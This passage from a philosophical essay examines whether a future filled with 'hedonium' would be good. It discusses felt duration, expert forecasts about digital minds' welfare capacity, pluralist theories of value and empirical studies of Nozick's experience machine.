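The last row of the table is based on the assumption that a fast mind gains nothing from its speed. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, challenges the common assumption that a pain or pleasure counts for more if it feels longer. He first distinguishes how long an experience feels from how long one believes it lasted. Someone in pain for six minutes who believes throughout that it is only five is no better off for her mistake. So if felt duration matters, it must be part of the experience itself, and he considers two theories of what that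 part could be.

One theory is that time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up compared with events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped felt like five minutes. Mogensen accepts that the theory may explain this feeling, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because other thoughts go by faster while it lasts. Faster thinking could make the pain more intense, for example by causing panic, but that would not be a difference in length.

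The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that more frames make an event feel longer. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and that counting frames would give absurd results for it. If each uninterrupted stretch of its experience counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

More frames might matter if there were unconscious gaps between them. Suppose that each frame lasts $x$ milliseconds and is followed by a gap of $y$ milliseconds. Fitting in more frames would fill the gaps with experience, but could increase the total by a factor of at most

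$$1 + \frac{y}{x}.$$

If consciousness comes in frames of 10 milliseconds separated by gaps of 30, filling the gaps could make a pain at most four times worse. For this to make a pain a million times worse, ordinary consciousness would have to occupy only a millionth of our waking lives. Mogensen adds that even then, the pain would be worse because it fills more clock time.

Defenders of felt time usually appeal to simulations. In one example, tiny probes record everything that happens in a woman's brain throughout her life, and engineers later simulate the whole life in under an hour on one computer and over decades on another. If both simulations are conscious, they seem to contain the same experiences, and neither subject could tell whether she was in the fast one or the slow one. So it seems both lives should feel equally good.

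Mogensen replies that we have to decide which moments to compare before we can call two lives indistinguishable. If we match moments by clock time, the lives are very different. If we match them by their place in the sequence of experiences, we have already assumed that clock time doesn't matter. Allowing any one-to-one matching doesn't help, because the moments in one second of constant pain can be matched with the moments in two seconds of it, and the longer pain is surely worse.

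A defender can answer that the two seconds of pain contain twice as much brain activity, whereas the two simulations contain the same amount. When Mogensen (2023) posted an earlier version of the paper, a commenter on the EA Forum made a similar case with two identical brains, one of which runs twice as fast. Mogensen answered that he hadn't tried to prove that these brains differ in well-being, only that a popular reason for treating them as equal is bad, namely that abstract models of computation don't specify how long each step takes. He thinks this only shows that the models leave something out, because experience does unfold in time.

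Measuring pleasure by clock time also has strange implications. If running a mind 1,000 times slower cut its use of resources in proportion, anyone who wanted more pleasure should slow every happy mind down. A second of bliss would then take nearly 17 minutes and count for 1,000 times as much, though the mind would notice no difference. Mogensen isn't committed to this, since in the earlier version he allowed that neither kind of duration might matter in itself. The implication is still a good reason not to switch to clock time just because felt time is hard to explain.

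The dispute over subjective time matters most to hedonists. The forum post *The Subject in Subjective Time* considers the argument that we should measure time subjectively because we measure happiness that way, and objects that this seems irrelevant to other theories of well-being. If what matters to someone is that her children flourish, thinking twice as fast doesn't make their flourishing twice as good for her.

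### What experts expected in 2025

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy and 7 professional forecasters. Most of the others were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider digital minds plausible or important were probably overrepresented, so the results are a better guide to this group's views than to those of experts in general.

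The median respondent gave a 90 per cent probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent probability that someone will eventually create one, with 40 per cent by 2040 and 65 per cent by 2100. The survey counted as digital minds only conscious systems with roughly as much capacity for well-being as a typical human, or more. The median probability that an unconscious computer system could have well-being was 10 per cent.

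Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that someone creates a digital mind by 2040 using machine learning. The median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years and a trillion within ten. Respondents expected only a minority of digital well-being after ten years to come from individual minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity. The median estimate of that share was 7.5 per cent and the mean was 23.1 per cent, though the most common answer was zero.

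Many sceptics thought ten years was too short for the necessary breakthroughs. Others saw no commercial reason to build such minds, since many smaller systems would be cheaper and easier to manage. Some doubted that well-being would keep pace with computing power. But some respondents saw no clear upper limit to a digital mind's well-being, and thought utilitarians might deliberately create minds with enormous capacities for it. Some argued that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. That is some evidence that capacity can vary greatly, but weaker evidence about efficiency, because a human brain has tens of thousands of times as many neurons as a bee's. A human with 1,000 times the bee's capacity would therefore get less well-being from each neuron.

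One respondent argued that if any of these minds exist, they could easily account for most of the total well-being, which affects how to read the median. Suppose that every other digital mind has human capacity and that well-being is proportional to capacity. If one mind in a thousand has 1,000 times that capacity, such minds already have half the well-being. For their share to be 7.5 per cent, only about one mind in 12,000 could be like this. A more natural reading of many of the low answers is that respondents thought these minds would probably not exist, but might have most of the well-being if they did.

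The survey also provides little evidence about super-beneficiaries in Shulman and Bostrom's sense. A trillion digital minds with human capacity and tiny running costs would be super-beneficiaries by their definition, yet none would count towards the 7.5 per cent. Counting minds, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) mainly does, wouldn't be enough either, because a count doesn't measure how much each mind can feel or how much it costs to run.

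### Does "1,000 times human welfare" mean anything?

Some respondents doubted that the question made sense. We can understand 1,000 times as many hours of ordinary happiness, but 1,000 times the intensity is much harder to interpret. It is also unclear where the human scale ends, and whether someone's capacity depends on the most extreme feelings she could have or on her usual ones.

Mathers doubts that the greatest possible pleasure differs between minds. It is not obvious what makes one person's pleasure more intense than another's, and he thinks that one of the best solutions to this problem implies that every mind capable of pleasure has the same maximum. If so, a digital mind could spend more time at that maximum but could not exceed it.

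A commenter replied that people's scales may have different shapes. Suppose your worst pain is 20 times as intense as your best pleasure, and mine is 40 times as intense as my best pleasure. If our best pleasures are equally intense, my worst pain is twice as intense as yours, so we can't line up the top, the bottom and the zero point for everyone. Mathers accepted that the simple version of his proposal probably fails for this reason.

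The same commenter suggested comparing very different minds by starting with a digital copy of a human brain and changing it one step at a time, for example by making the cells that produce pain more sensitive. If every step makes the same experience more intense, the final mind must feel it more intensely than the original did. But if some steps intensify the experience and others weaken it, there might be no way to rank the final mind against the original. Even if every step intensifies it, there may be no fact about *how much* more intense it has become.

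Someone who wants to maximise total pleasure needs that number to work out whether one enhanced mind outweighs ten people or ten thousand. Low running costs don't raise the same problem. If engineers could make a conscious digital copy of a happy person and run it for a hundredth of what it costs to keep her alive, we could compare the two directly, since both would feel the same pleasures at the same intensity.

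## The case that a good future needs more than pleasure

Most people who reject hedonium accept that it would be pleasant but object that it would lack other things worth having, such as knowledge, love and freedom. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about AI and the future, describes meeting a futurist who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were possible and said he would make sure never to take one. He wanted people to make discoveries and to enjoy making them, and he thought each was worth less without the other.

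He doesn't think other goods have value in a universe without minds. He imagines a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where no one will ever see them, and says he wouldn't value it as an end. Moore held, by contrast, that a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if nobody ever saw either. A pluralist can agree with hedonists that nothing matters without experience, without sharing Moore's view, and still think that a good future takes more than pleasant experience.

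### Wanting more than pleasure

Hedonists sometimes reply that we want discoveries only because we expect to enjoy them. That is psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate us, and it is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dying person who fights to stay alive although she knows she has much pain and little or no pleasure ahead of her. A psychological hedonist can always suggest a hidden pleasure, but being able to suggest one is no reason to think it motivates her. Yudkowsky adds that happiness could be a result of everything we do without being our only reason for doing it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, the relief is one result, but it may not be the most important.

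None of this refutes ethical hedonism. Someone can consistently say that she would refuse the pill because of how her mind works, and that her life would go better if she took it. Similarly, smokers often keep smoking while believing that they would be better off if they quit. So Yudkowsky's refusal counts against ethical hedonism only if what we want, after careful thought, is a guide to what is good. Pluralists think it is. Sinhababu thinks our moral intuitions are too unreliable to be such a guide, and he could say the same about our wish for real discoveries.

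Pluralists have a stronger argument when it doesn't depend on people's motives. Suppose that a civilisation and a block of hedonium contain exactly the same amount of pleasure, and you can save only one. An axiological hedonist has to be indifferent between them, unless the choice affects others. Almost everyone else would save the civilisation, including people who could never live in it.

### How the theories rank hedonium

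Desire theories give weaker grounds for rejecting hedonium than one might expect. On these theories, well-being requires getting what you want, so it isn't enough that hedonium has no unmet desires, since a rock has none either. If hedonium wants nothing, a desire theorist should say that it has no well-being. But if Heathwood is right that pleasure consists in wanting one's own sensations, hedonium has a vast number of satisfied desires, and a desire theorist who wants to maximize satisfied desires should welcome it.

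Some desire theorists hold that creating a desire in order to satisfy it does no good, just as you do me no favour by making me thirsty and then gime water. On that view hedonium is worth no more than empty space, but the same is true of a thriving civilisation of new people. Other desire theorists count only the desires someone would have if she were fully informed. This would strengthen the case against hedonium if a bare reward circuit would want more from life once it knew more, but there is probably no fact about what it would want. Desire theorists can still object on behalf of people alive today, many of whom want the future to contain love and art, although hedonium's desires would soon outnumber theirs if desires simply add up.

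*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) discusses a future filled with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. An objective list theorist might think this future has lost almost everything of value.

An objective list theory can still favor hedonium, even though it counts goods other than pleasure. Suppose a person's life contains one unit of pleasure and four units of other goods, and hedonium would get 1,000 units of pleasure from the same energy. If we add everything up, hedonium totals 1,000 and the person's life totals 5. To prefer the person, an objective list theorist must either value the other goods in her life at more than 999 units of pleasure or give up simple addition.

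Perfectionists can reach different conclusions about hedonium, depending on what they think makes a life good. If only rationality counts, hedonium is worthless however good it feels. If a being does well by fully exercising the capacities of its kind, hedonium seems to flourish, because its only capacity is to feel pleasure and it exercises that perfectly. A perfectionist can avoid the second result by ranking kinds as well as individuals, but she then needs a reason, other than a preference for her own kind, to rank beings that reason above things that only feel.

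Some hedonists would resist hedonium too. Mill left it to experienced judges to decide which pleasures are higher, and assumed they would choose those of the intellect and imagination. But judges who spent a week in hedonium's state and then got their memories and faculties back might well choose to return. Mill thought that people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher ones. That may be true of some of them, but he could use the same argument to dismiss any judges who disagreed with him.

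The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Mill's view requires that there be several basic kinds of pleasure and that whatever distinguishes them adds value of its own. A hedonist who accepts this could still want to fill the universe with a single pleasure, but it would have to be the best kind, perhaps rapture at a piece of music, in a mind able to hear it.

The philosopher Fred Feldman treats pleasure as the attitude of being pleased about something. He thinks this attitude needn't have any particular feel, though he recognises a separate, sensory kind of pleasure that does. He has also developed versions of hedonism that adjust the value of a pleasure according to its object. In a truth-adjusted version, a pleasure is worth more if what you are pleased about is real. Al Gore, for example, might briefly have been pleased that he had won the 2000 American presidential election,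 but his pleasure would have been worth more if he had actually won. In a desert-adjusted version, a pleasure is worth more if its object deserves to be enjoyed.

Euphoria about nothing does badly on all of these versions. But a designer could satisfy them with a fairly small mind that is forever delighted by one true and deserving fact, such as the elegance of a proof. If the attitude doesn't have to feel like anything, that mind could be delighted without feeling anything, which seems a good reason to keep some felt pleasure in the theory.

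### When there is nothing left to do

Objecting to hedonium is easier than describing something better. Much of the point of work, medicine and research is to address problems that advanced technology might solve. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which no practical purpose needs human effort and people can redesign their own nature. He asks what would still be worth having and offers five defences against futility.

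Bostrom starts with pleasure itself, which concedes a good deal to the hedonist. He then adds the texture of experience, meaning what our pleasures are like and what they are about. The Independent gives the example of people with enhanced minds who can appreciate natural beauty or quantum physics in new ways. People could also be active and absorbed in things done for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as climbers do when they climb Everest though nobody needs them to. And they could stay involved in each other's lives and cultures. For example, a present you make by hand for someone you love has value because it comes from you, even though a machine could make a better one.

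Hedonium has only pleasure. A hedonist will say that the other four are valuable because they feel good, and that engineers could supply the feelings directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* applies this argument to meaning. People often describe a drug trip or a mystical vision as the most meaningful experience of their lives, so a civilisation that can produce bliss on demand could presumably produce a deep sense of meaning too.

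If purpose is valuable only as a feeling, hedonium can have it. Bostrom's example of a handmade present is the best answer, because the recipient wants the present to come from the giver, and neither person's feelings can make that true. Artificial purpose is a weaker defence. Someone who could redesign her own desires might give herself a lifelong passion for keeping her lawn exactly three centimetres high. She would have a purpose, but it is hard to see why that would make the universe better.

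### Could losing one value ruin the future?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) goes further than pluralism. He argues that a future could keep nearly all of our many values, lose just one, and be worth almost nothing. He imagines a mind that shares almost all our values but never gets bored, so it replays one wonderful experience until the end of time. Another mind values our feelings but not the things they are about, so it feels that it has found a perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but feels nothing, so nobody enjoys them.

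Hedonium would have the faults of the first two minds, but not of the third. Yudkowsky would welcome a future full of beings unlike us, with pleasures and projects we could never understand, provided they were conscious, enjoyed their lives, kept finding new things to do and cared about more than their own feelings.

His argument mixes psychology with ethics. The psychological part is that evolution gave humans many separate values, which other intelligent minds needn't share. Boredom is his example, since an efficient agent would explore only as much as it needed to, then keep repeating the best option it had found. A hedonist can accept all of this and add only that some of the values evolution gave us don't matter.

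The ethical claim is that a future without one of these values would be almost worthless. Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on most of his earlier essays, so here the argument rests on the imagined minds. They are strong support for the view that such a future would be much worse, but not that it would be almost worthless. A universe that replays one blissful experience forever seems worse than a lively civilisation but better than a universe of paperclips.

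Yudkowsky's verdict would make sense if values multiplied. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model in which the worth of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each of which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.03.$$

A future better than three quarters of the others scores only about 0.034, while one better than 99.9 per cent of them scores about 0.48. So a future can be better than most and still have only about 7 per cent of the value of an exceptionally good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, similarly, total utilitarianism gives an enormous civilisation almost no value if it contains the wrong kind of being. What hedonists value is therefore also easily lost, since hedonium that felt nothing would be worthless.

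### What a mixture costs

Moore called a whole whose value differs from the sum of its parts an organic unity. Yudkowsky's view of discovery is an example, since a real discovery and someone's joy in it are worth more together than they would be apart. Here is a simple way to give that idea numbers. Let $p$ be the amount of pleasure in a future and $g$ the amount of everything else worth having, and suppose that the future's value is

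$$V = \sqrt{p\,g}.$$

Suppose a unit of pleasure takes the same resources as a unit of everything else, and there are enough resources for 100 units in total. An even split gives a value of 50, 90 units of pleasure and 10 of everything else give 30, and 100 units of pleasure alone give zero.

This rule stops hedonium from outranking the person, but it has serious drawbacks. It makes hedonium no better than paperclips, and it makes a world of contented animals worthless if they have no knowledge, friendships or achievements. We could avoid this by also letting pleasure count by itself, so that $V = p + \sqrt{p\,g}$. But then the person with one unit of pleasure and four of other goods scores 3, while the hedonium that uses the same energy scores 1,000. A pluralist who wants to give simple pleasures some value and still prefer the person probably has to limit how much value pleasure alone can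 add.

### Lopsided lives

In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) turns this kind of problem into an argument for hedonism. He imagines the opposite of hedonium, a life with no pleasure, a lot of pain, and any amount of knowledge, friendship and rationality. Pummer finds it plausible that once such a life contains enough pain, its well-being can't rise above some limit, however much knowledge or friendship we add. Hedonism implies this, since it holds that knowledge and friendship add nothing by themselves. He argues that pluralists can get the same result only by accepting something hard to believe.

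They could say that the limit applies only above a certain amount of pain. Suppose two pleasureless lives are identical except that one has slightly more pain, just enough to cross that threshold. If we give both the same huge boost in knowledge and friendship, the life with less pain can become as good as we like, while the other stays under the limit. A tiny difference in pain then makes an unlimited difference to how good the lives can be, which Pummer calls hypersensitivity. Making the threshold vague may not help, because on two leading theories of vagueness, some pair of lives still falls on opposite sides of it, even if nobody can say which pair.

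Pluralists could deny that a painful life can contain unlimited knowledge or friendship. But Pummer thinks a possible being could always live longer or think faster, and so acquire more of both.

The remaining option is to cap how much the other goods can *contribute* to a life. Pummer illustrates this with a cap of 1,000 and four painless lives that have 100 units of pleasure each:

| Units of other goods | What they add to well-being |
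|---|---|
| 5 | 300 |
| 200 | 999 |
| 500 | 999.99 |
| 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

Going from 5 units to 200 adds 699 points of well-being, while going from 500 to 20 million adds less than a hundredth of a point. Pummer finds it implausible that the second, much larger increase could matter so little.

The rule $V = \sqrt{p\,g}$, where $p$ is the pleasure in a life and $g$ is its other goods, has the hypersensitivity problem. A life with no pleasure scores zero whatever else it contains. Adding a millionth of a unit of pleasure to a life with a trillion units of other goods raises its score from zero to 1,000, and the increase grows without limit as the other goods increase. If a life's value is instead the smaller of $p$ and $g$, a tiny amount of pleasure makes only a tiny difference, but adding more of the other goods is worth nothing once they exceed pleasure.

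Pluralists who reject hedonium face the same choice in reverse. They want to say that a future without knowledge, love or achievement can't be very good, however much pleasure it has. If they apply the square-root rule to the future as a whole, adding one pair of friends to a galaxy of hedonium could make that future very good. If they cap the value of pleasure, they have to say that beyond some point further bliss hardly matters. Capping the value of pleasure within each life wouldn't limit the total, because a builder could divide the same bliss among more minds.

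A pluralist could deny that there is any limit on how good a painful life can be. Pummer therefore describes a harder case, a life with no pleasure and severe pain at *every* moment. Humans in constant agony could not pay enough attention to learn anything or be good friends, but Pummer thinks there could be a being whose pleasures and pains were swapped while everything else about its life stayed the same. This possibility depends on pain being a felt quality separate from what it makes us do, which many theories of pain deny.

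Pummer expects pressures like these to push us towards simpler theories, and probably towards hedonism. He admits parallel arguments might support other simple theories. For example, it may also seem that a life full of frustrated desires can't be very good, whatever else it contains. He suspects these arguments would be weaker, and that hedonism would have an advantage anyway because most people already agree that pleasure is good.

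Hedonists have a similar problem, because they care about both intensity and duration. Many people think that no length of very mild pleasure could be better than 1,000 years of ecstasy, and a hedonist who agrees needs a sharp line or a cap. Pummer answers that hedonists can give up this intuition, because the intuition that duration matters is stronger. A pluralist can likewise reply that she is more confident that love matters than that the 20-millionth unit of knowledge does. Of the options Pummer offers, a cap seems the easiest to accept, since we already believe that many good things matter less as we get more of them.

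### Mass-producing the other goods

Even if pluralists are right, the best future by their standards could be as strange as hedonium. The reasoning that leads a hedonist to copy the most efficient mind applies to other goods too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if value grows in proportion to the resources we use, each parcel of matter and energy contributes separately to the total. The best future would then consist of copies of the most efficient arrangement, whether that arrangement contains one good or several.

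For a hedonist, the best arrangement of matter might be a computer the size of a sugar cube that experiences a moment of bliss. A desire theorist might want minds with one easily satisfied wish, and a perfectionist who cares only about reason might want machines that prove theorems. A pluralist might want two small minds that become friends, make a discovery together, enjoy it and stop after an afternoon. A universe filled with copies of that afternoon would contain friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure, but many people who dislike hedonium would dislike this too. They could add variety to their list of goods, but it would have to be variety across the whole future, so the value of each part would depend on what the other parts contained.

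These views also require a near-best future to be vast. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, wonderfully happy and at peace. About 20 billion galaxies are within our reach, so if value adds up without limit, even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would have only a 20-billionth of the value of the best future we could achieve. Someone who held such a view should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise.

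A cap on the value of the future could avoid this, but only if it applies to the difference that humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe, which may be infinite and contain many other civilisations, whatever we do adds only a tiny amount to a huge total. Over such a small range, even a curve that levels off is nearly straight, so we should still act as if value had no limit. A cap on humanity's contribution would allow a pluralist to be satisfied with something like common-sense utopia, but it would also imply that the same extra lives could be worth more if another civilisation created them.

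## Does it matter whether pleasure is connected to reality?

Many pluralists want the future to contain real friends and real discoveries, not just the feeling of having them. Robert Nozick gives the best-known argument that the difference matters. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagines a machine that can give you any experience you desire. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are actually floating in a tank. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life.

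He adds several stipulations to keep the question simple:

- You choose your experiences from a large library based on other people's lives, so a poor imagination won't limit you.
- You choose two years' worth at a time, then spend a few minutes or hours outside the tank choosing the next two.
- While inside, you don't know that you are in the machine.
- Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you outside, and you should ignore the problem of who would service the machines.
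- Any distress you feel just before plugging in doesn't count.

In a second version, from 1989, Nozick dropped the breaks and had trustworthy aliens run the machines. He also made clear that he was asking whether the machine offers the best possible life, or one that ties for best, not whether it is better than a life of torture.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has long been in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. The machine also limits us to a human-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper. Nozick then imagines other machines that would answer some of these objections. One turns us into whatever sort of person we would like to be, and another produces in the world any result that we would have produced.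 He finds these machines disturbing too, because they live our lives for us.

### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

As an argument against hedonism about well-being, the thought experiment goes like this:

1. Most reasonable people, thinking only of their own good, would refuse the machine.
2. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality is good for them in itself.
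4. Hedonism implies that nothing except pleasure is good for anyone in itself.
5. So hedonism is false.

Step 3 is the weakest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people value wealth, yet someone who doesn't care about wealth isn't necessarily making a mistake. What people value is at best evidence of what is good for them, and it is good evidence only if nothing else better explains why they value it.

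Nozick recognised in 1989 that his argument couldn't depend on our desire for reality. If the machine were bad for us only because we want reality, it would be good for the minority who would happily plug in. So he claimed that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important. This avoids the problem, but his argument then relies on our ability to detect what is important, which Sinhababu would question.

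Steps 1 and 2 are claims about what people choose and why, so experiments can test them. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) rejects both on the evidence.

### Two lives that feel the same

In 2016 the philosopher Eden Lin proposed comparing two lives that contain exactly the same experiences but are differently related to reality, instead of asking whether anyone would plug into an experience machine. Crisp had already described such a pair. In one life, a person writes a great novel, makes important discoveries and loves people. The other life feels identical from beginning to end but takes place inside the machine. Hedonists have to say that the two lives are equally good for the person living them, but most of us think the first is better. Nobody in this comparison has to leave a familiar life or trust a new machine, so fear of change can't explain our preference.

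De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that the first life also does more for other people, and that we may be confusing what is better for the world with what is better for her. To test this, suppose that in the real life she proves theorems alone and burns them before she dies, so they benefit no one else. Her life still seems somewhat better to me than its imitation, as it would to many pluralists, but the difference is less striking than with the novel.

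Buscicchi has another objection, which he calls the freebie problem. Nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true. If there is a probability $p$ that contact with reality is good for us, and it would add an amount $r$ to a life, then choosing the real life brings an expected gain of

$$p \times r,$$

which is more than zero however small $p$ is. Since both lives are equally pleasant, the gain costs nothing. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure of hedonism should therefore choose the real life.

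This is a serious problem for an experiment by the philosopher Richard Rowland, in which more than 90 per cent of participants said that a stranger should choose the real one of two equally pleasant lives. Rowland didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. It is a weaker objection to Lin, who asks which life is better, not which to choose. People can sensibly choose something without believing it is better, as when they accept a free lottery ticket that they believe will lose. But Lin's comparison can't show *how much* reality matters. It would refute hedonism even if a lifetime of contact with reality were worth no more than one hot bath. To find out whether people would give up much pleasure for reality, we need a case like Nozick's, where choosing reality means giving up pleasure.

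### What people choose

Nozick only guessed that people would refuse to enter the experience machine. He was "sharing his own intuition", as the philosopher Frank Hindriks put it in the BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024). For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave Nozick's original scenario to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of the 79 (84 per cent) preferred reality, as Nozick had guessed.

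Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, reversed the question. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine that a stranger comes to their door, explains that they have spent their whole lives in an experience machine by mistake, and asks whether they would like to leave. When De Brigard told students nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose reality. The figure was 50 per cent when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13 per cent when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison.

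The Monaco result is the most interesting, because those students could apparently have had both reality and a luxurious life, and half still chose to stay in the machine. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. But each version had only 24 participants, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student, and the true value of the 54 per cent figure could easily be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. De Brigard also didn't give anyone Nozick's original case for comparison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the 13 per cent as the result for reversed machines in general, but it comes only from the prison version, which is close to the dire alternatives Nozick told readers to set aside.

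Weijers tried another way to remove the attraction of the familiar. He asked students to advise a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. This time 55 per cent favoured the machine, 40 points more than in Nozick's case. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 of those points to removing various distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to giving Boris a life already split between the machine and reality.

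Only the last change tests status quo bias without altering much else. Choosing for someone else may make us more objective, but it may also make us care less about what they would lose, since we often want strangers to be comfortable but friends to know the truth. In 1989, Nozick instead asked about our own children, and whether we would want them to live happily among people who secretly despised them.

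Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less disruptive ways of getting the same pleasure. They found that 29 per cent of people would use the machine, but 53 per cent would take an "experience pill". The pill is more familiar than a tank and electrodes, but it also leaves its user in the real world among real people. The experiment therefore can't show whether more people accepted the pill because they minded the technology less or because they liked keeping their contact with reality. The second explanation would support Nozick.

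Guido Löhr gave several versions of the experience machine thought experiment to philosophers and laypeople, and found that the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople ignored a stipulation or added something to the story. One philosopher explained, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." These results are a good reason not to give philosophers' intuitions special authority here, but they don't show which answer is right.

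The most useful later data come from Weijers's 2018 talk. He asked 140 American adults, recruited online, what would be best for them, and told them to ignore the effects on everyone else and assume that the machine always works. Of these, 58 per cent chose reality. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had entered their own machines and would never be in contact with them again. Only 32 per cent of this group chose reality.

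### Testing the hedonist replies

Hedonists have four main explanations for why people refuse. The first is status quo bias, which Weijers considers the best explanation in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*. The experiments suggest that it is part of the explanation. In an earlier run of the Boris study, in 2011, about 60 per cent of students favoured the machine when Boris had already spent half his life in one, and 48 per cent when he hadn't. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, even on the more lenient of the two common tests. In the later study, 45 per cent of students still recommended reality to Boris, though it meant giving up a great deal of pleasure. Weijers concludes that his fairer version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

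The philosopher Basil Smith denies that the preference is a bias. He thinks people stay where they are because they reasonably want to keep the people and places they love. This explanation is a problem both for those who think people value reality and for those who think they value only experience. Someone who stays in the machine to keep her simulated friends apparently doesn't care very much about reality. But someone who stays out because she wants her actual husband, even though the machine could give her the experience of an improved one, cares about something besides her own experience.

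The second reply is that people refuse because they don't trust the machine, which explains some of the refusals but not most of them. About a third of the students who refused in Nozick's original case gave reasons that conflicted with its stipulations, such as worrying that the machine would break. Another 10 per cent seemed to Weijers to have imagined extra problems, though he included people who found the machine unnatural, which is close to one of Nozick's own reasons. A further 9 per cent thought coming out every two years would be depressing. If we discard all these answers and assume the groups don't overlap, about 39 refusals remain against 16 acceptances out of every 100 students, so 71 per cent of those left would still refuse.

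The third reply is that people refuse because they have duties to others, even though Nozick told them to assume that nobody needs them. In Weijers's 2018 figures, the share choosing reality fell by 26 percentage points once family and friends had gone, which fits this reply and Smith's explanation equally well. People may have felt obliged to look after their families or wanted their families' real company, and only the first would help a hedonist. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, infers that people matter more to us than reality does. But in his first scenario the machine offered enhanced versions of participants' favourite people, and most still turned it down.

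The last reply is that valuing reality is useful. False beliefs lead to nasty surprises, so a person who cares about the truth will usually have a more pleasant life, and she may go on caring about it even in the imaginary case where doing so reduces her pleasure. This could well be true, but no experiment here tests it, and it is hard to combine with the explanation from status quo bias. If we had a deep and general attachment to reality, De Brigard's students should have been eager to leave the machine. The more refusals a hedonist attributes to familiarity, the fewer remain as evidence of an attachment to reality that needs explaining. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still favours explanations such as status quo bias and risk aversion.

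Together, the replies undermine step 2 as a claim about nearly everyone. Still, a sizeable minority, and in most versions a majority, would give up pleasure for reality even after the obvious distractions are removed. Hedonists have to say that all of these people are mistaken about their own good. That is possible, and it no longer looks absurd when so many others would take the pleasure.

### Hedonium has nothing to be wrong about

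Much of what disturbs people about the experience machine is deception, which is especially clear in Shelly Kagan's version. His businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them were pretending. Hedonium can't be deceived in this way, because it has no beliefs. Lin's comparison doesn't apply either. Bliss that isn't about anything doesn't represent the world as being any particular way, so there is no real life that it falsely imitates.

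But Nozick's three reasons don't depend on deception, and all of them apply to hedonium. Hedonium does nothing, has no character and isn't in contact with anything, so it lacks three goods if action, character and contact with reality are good in themselves. "Indeterminate blob" describes hedonium better than it describes the person in the tank, who at least has memories and a personality to return to.

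Nozick's experience machine can't show how much pleasure would make up for losing contact with reality. His readers compare one ordinary life with one life of pleasant illusions, whereas supporters of hedonium promise perhaps a thousand times as much pleasure from the same energy. Nozick's question is also about what is good for the person who plugs in, but engineers could turn a lifeless planet into hedonium without anyone plugging in. Someone could therefore consistently refuse the machine for herself and approve of converting the planet.

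In 2021, K. Inglis published an experiment that comes closer to the right question. She described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world, and asked students at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3 per cent said yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a question about everyone invites moral judgements rather than judgements about well-being. That is a fair criticism of the study as a test of hedonism about well-being, but the case for hedonium requires a moral judgement about the whole future. The result is still hard to interpret, because some students may have imagined boredom or squalor despite the description, and because someone could think such a future good without thinking we should aim for it.

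Pearce's proposal largely escapes the argument, because his redesigned people would see the world accurately, act in it and love each other. The experience pill is the closest thing to his programme that anyone has tested, and about half of the participants said they would take it. But Nozick also argued in 1989 that our emotions should fit the facts, and this still applies to Pearce's proposal. It gives critics another reason to object to feeling wonderful beside a friend's hospital bed.

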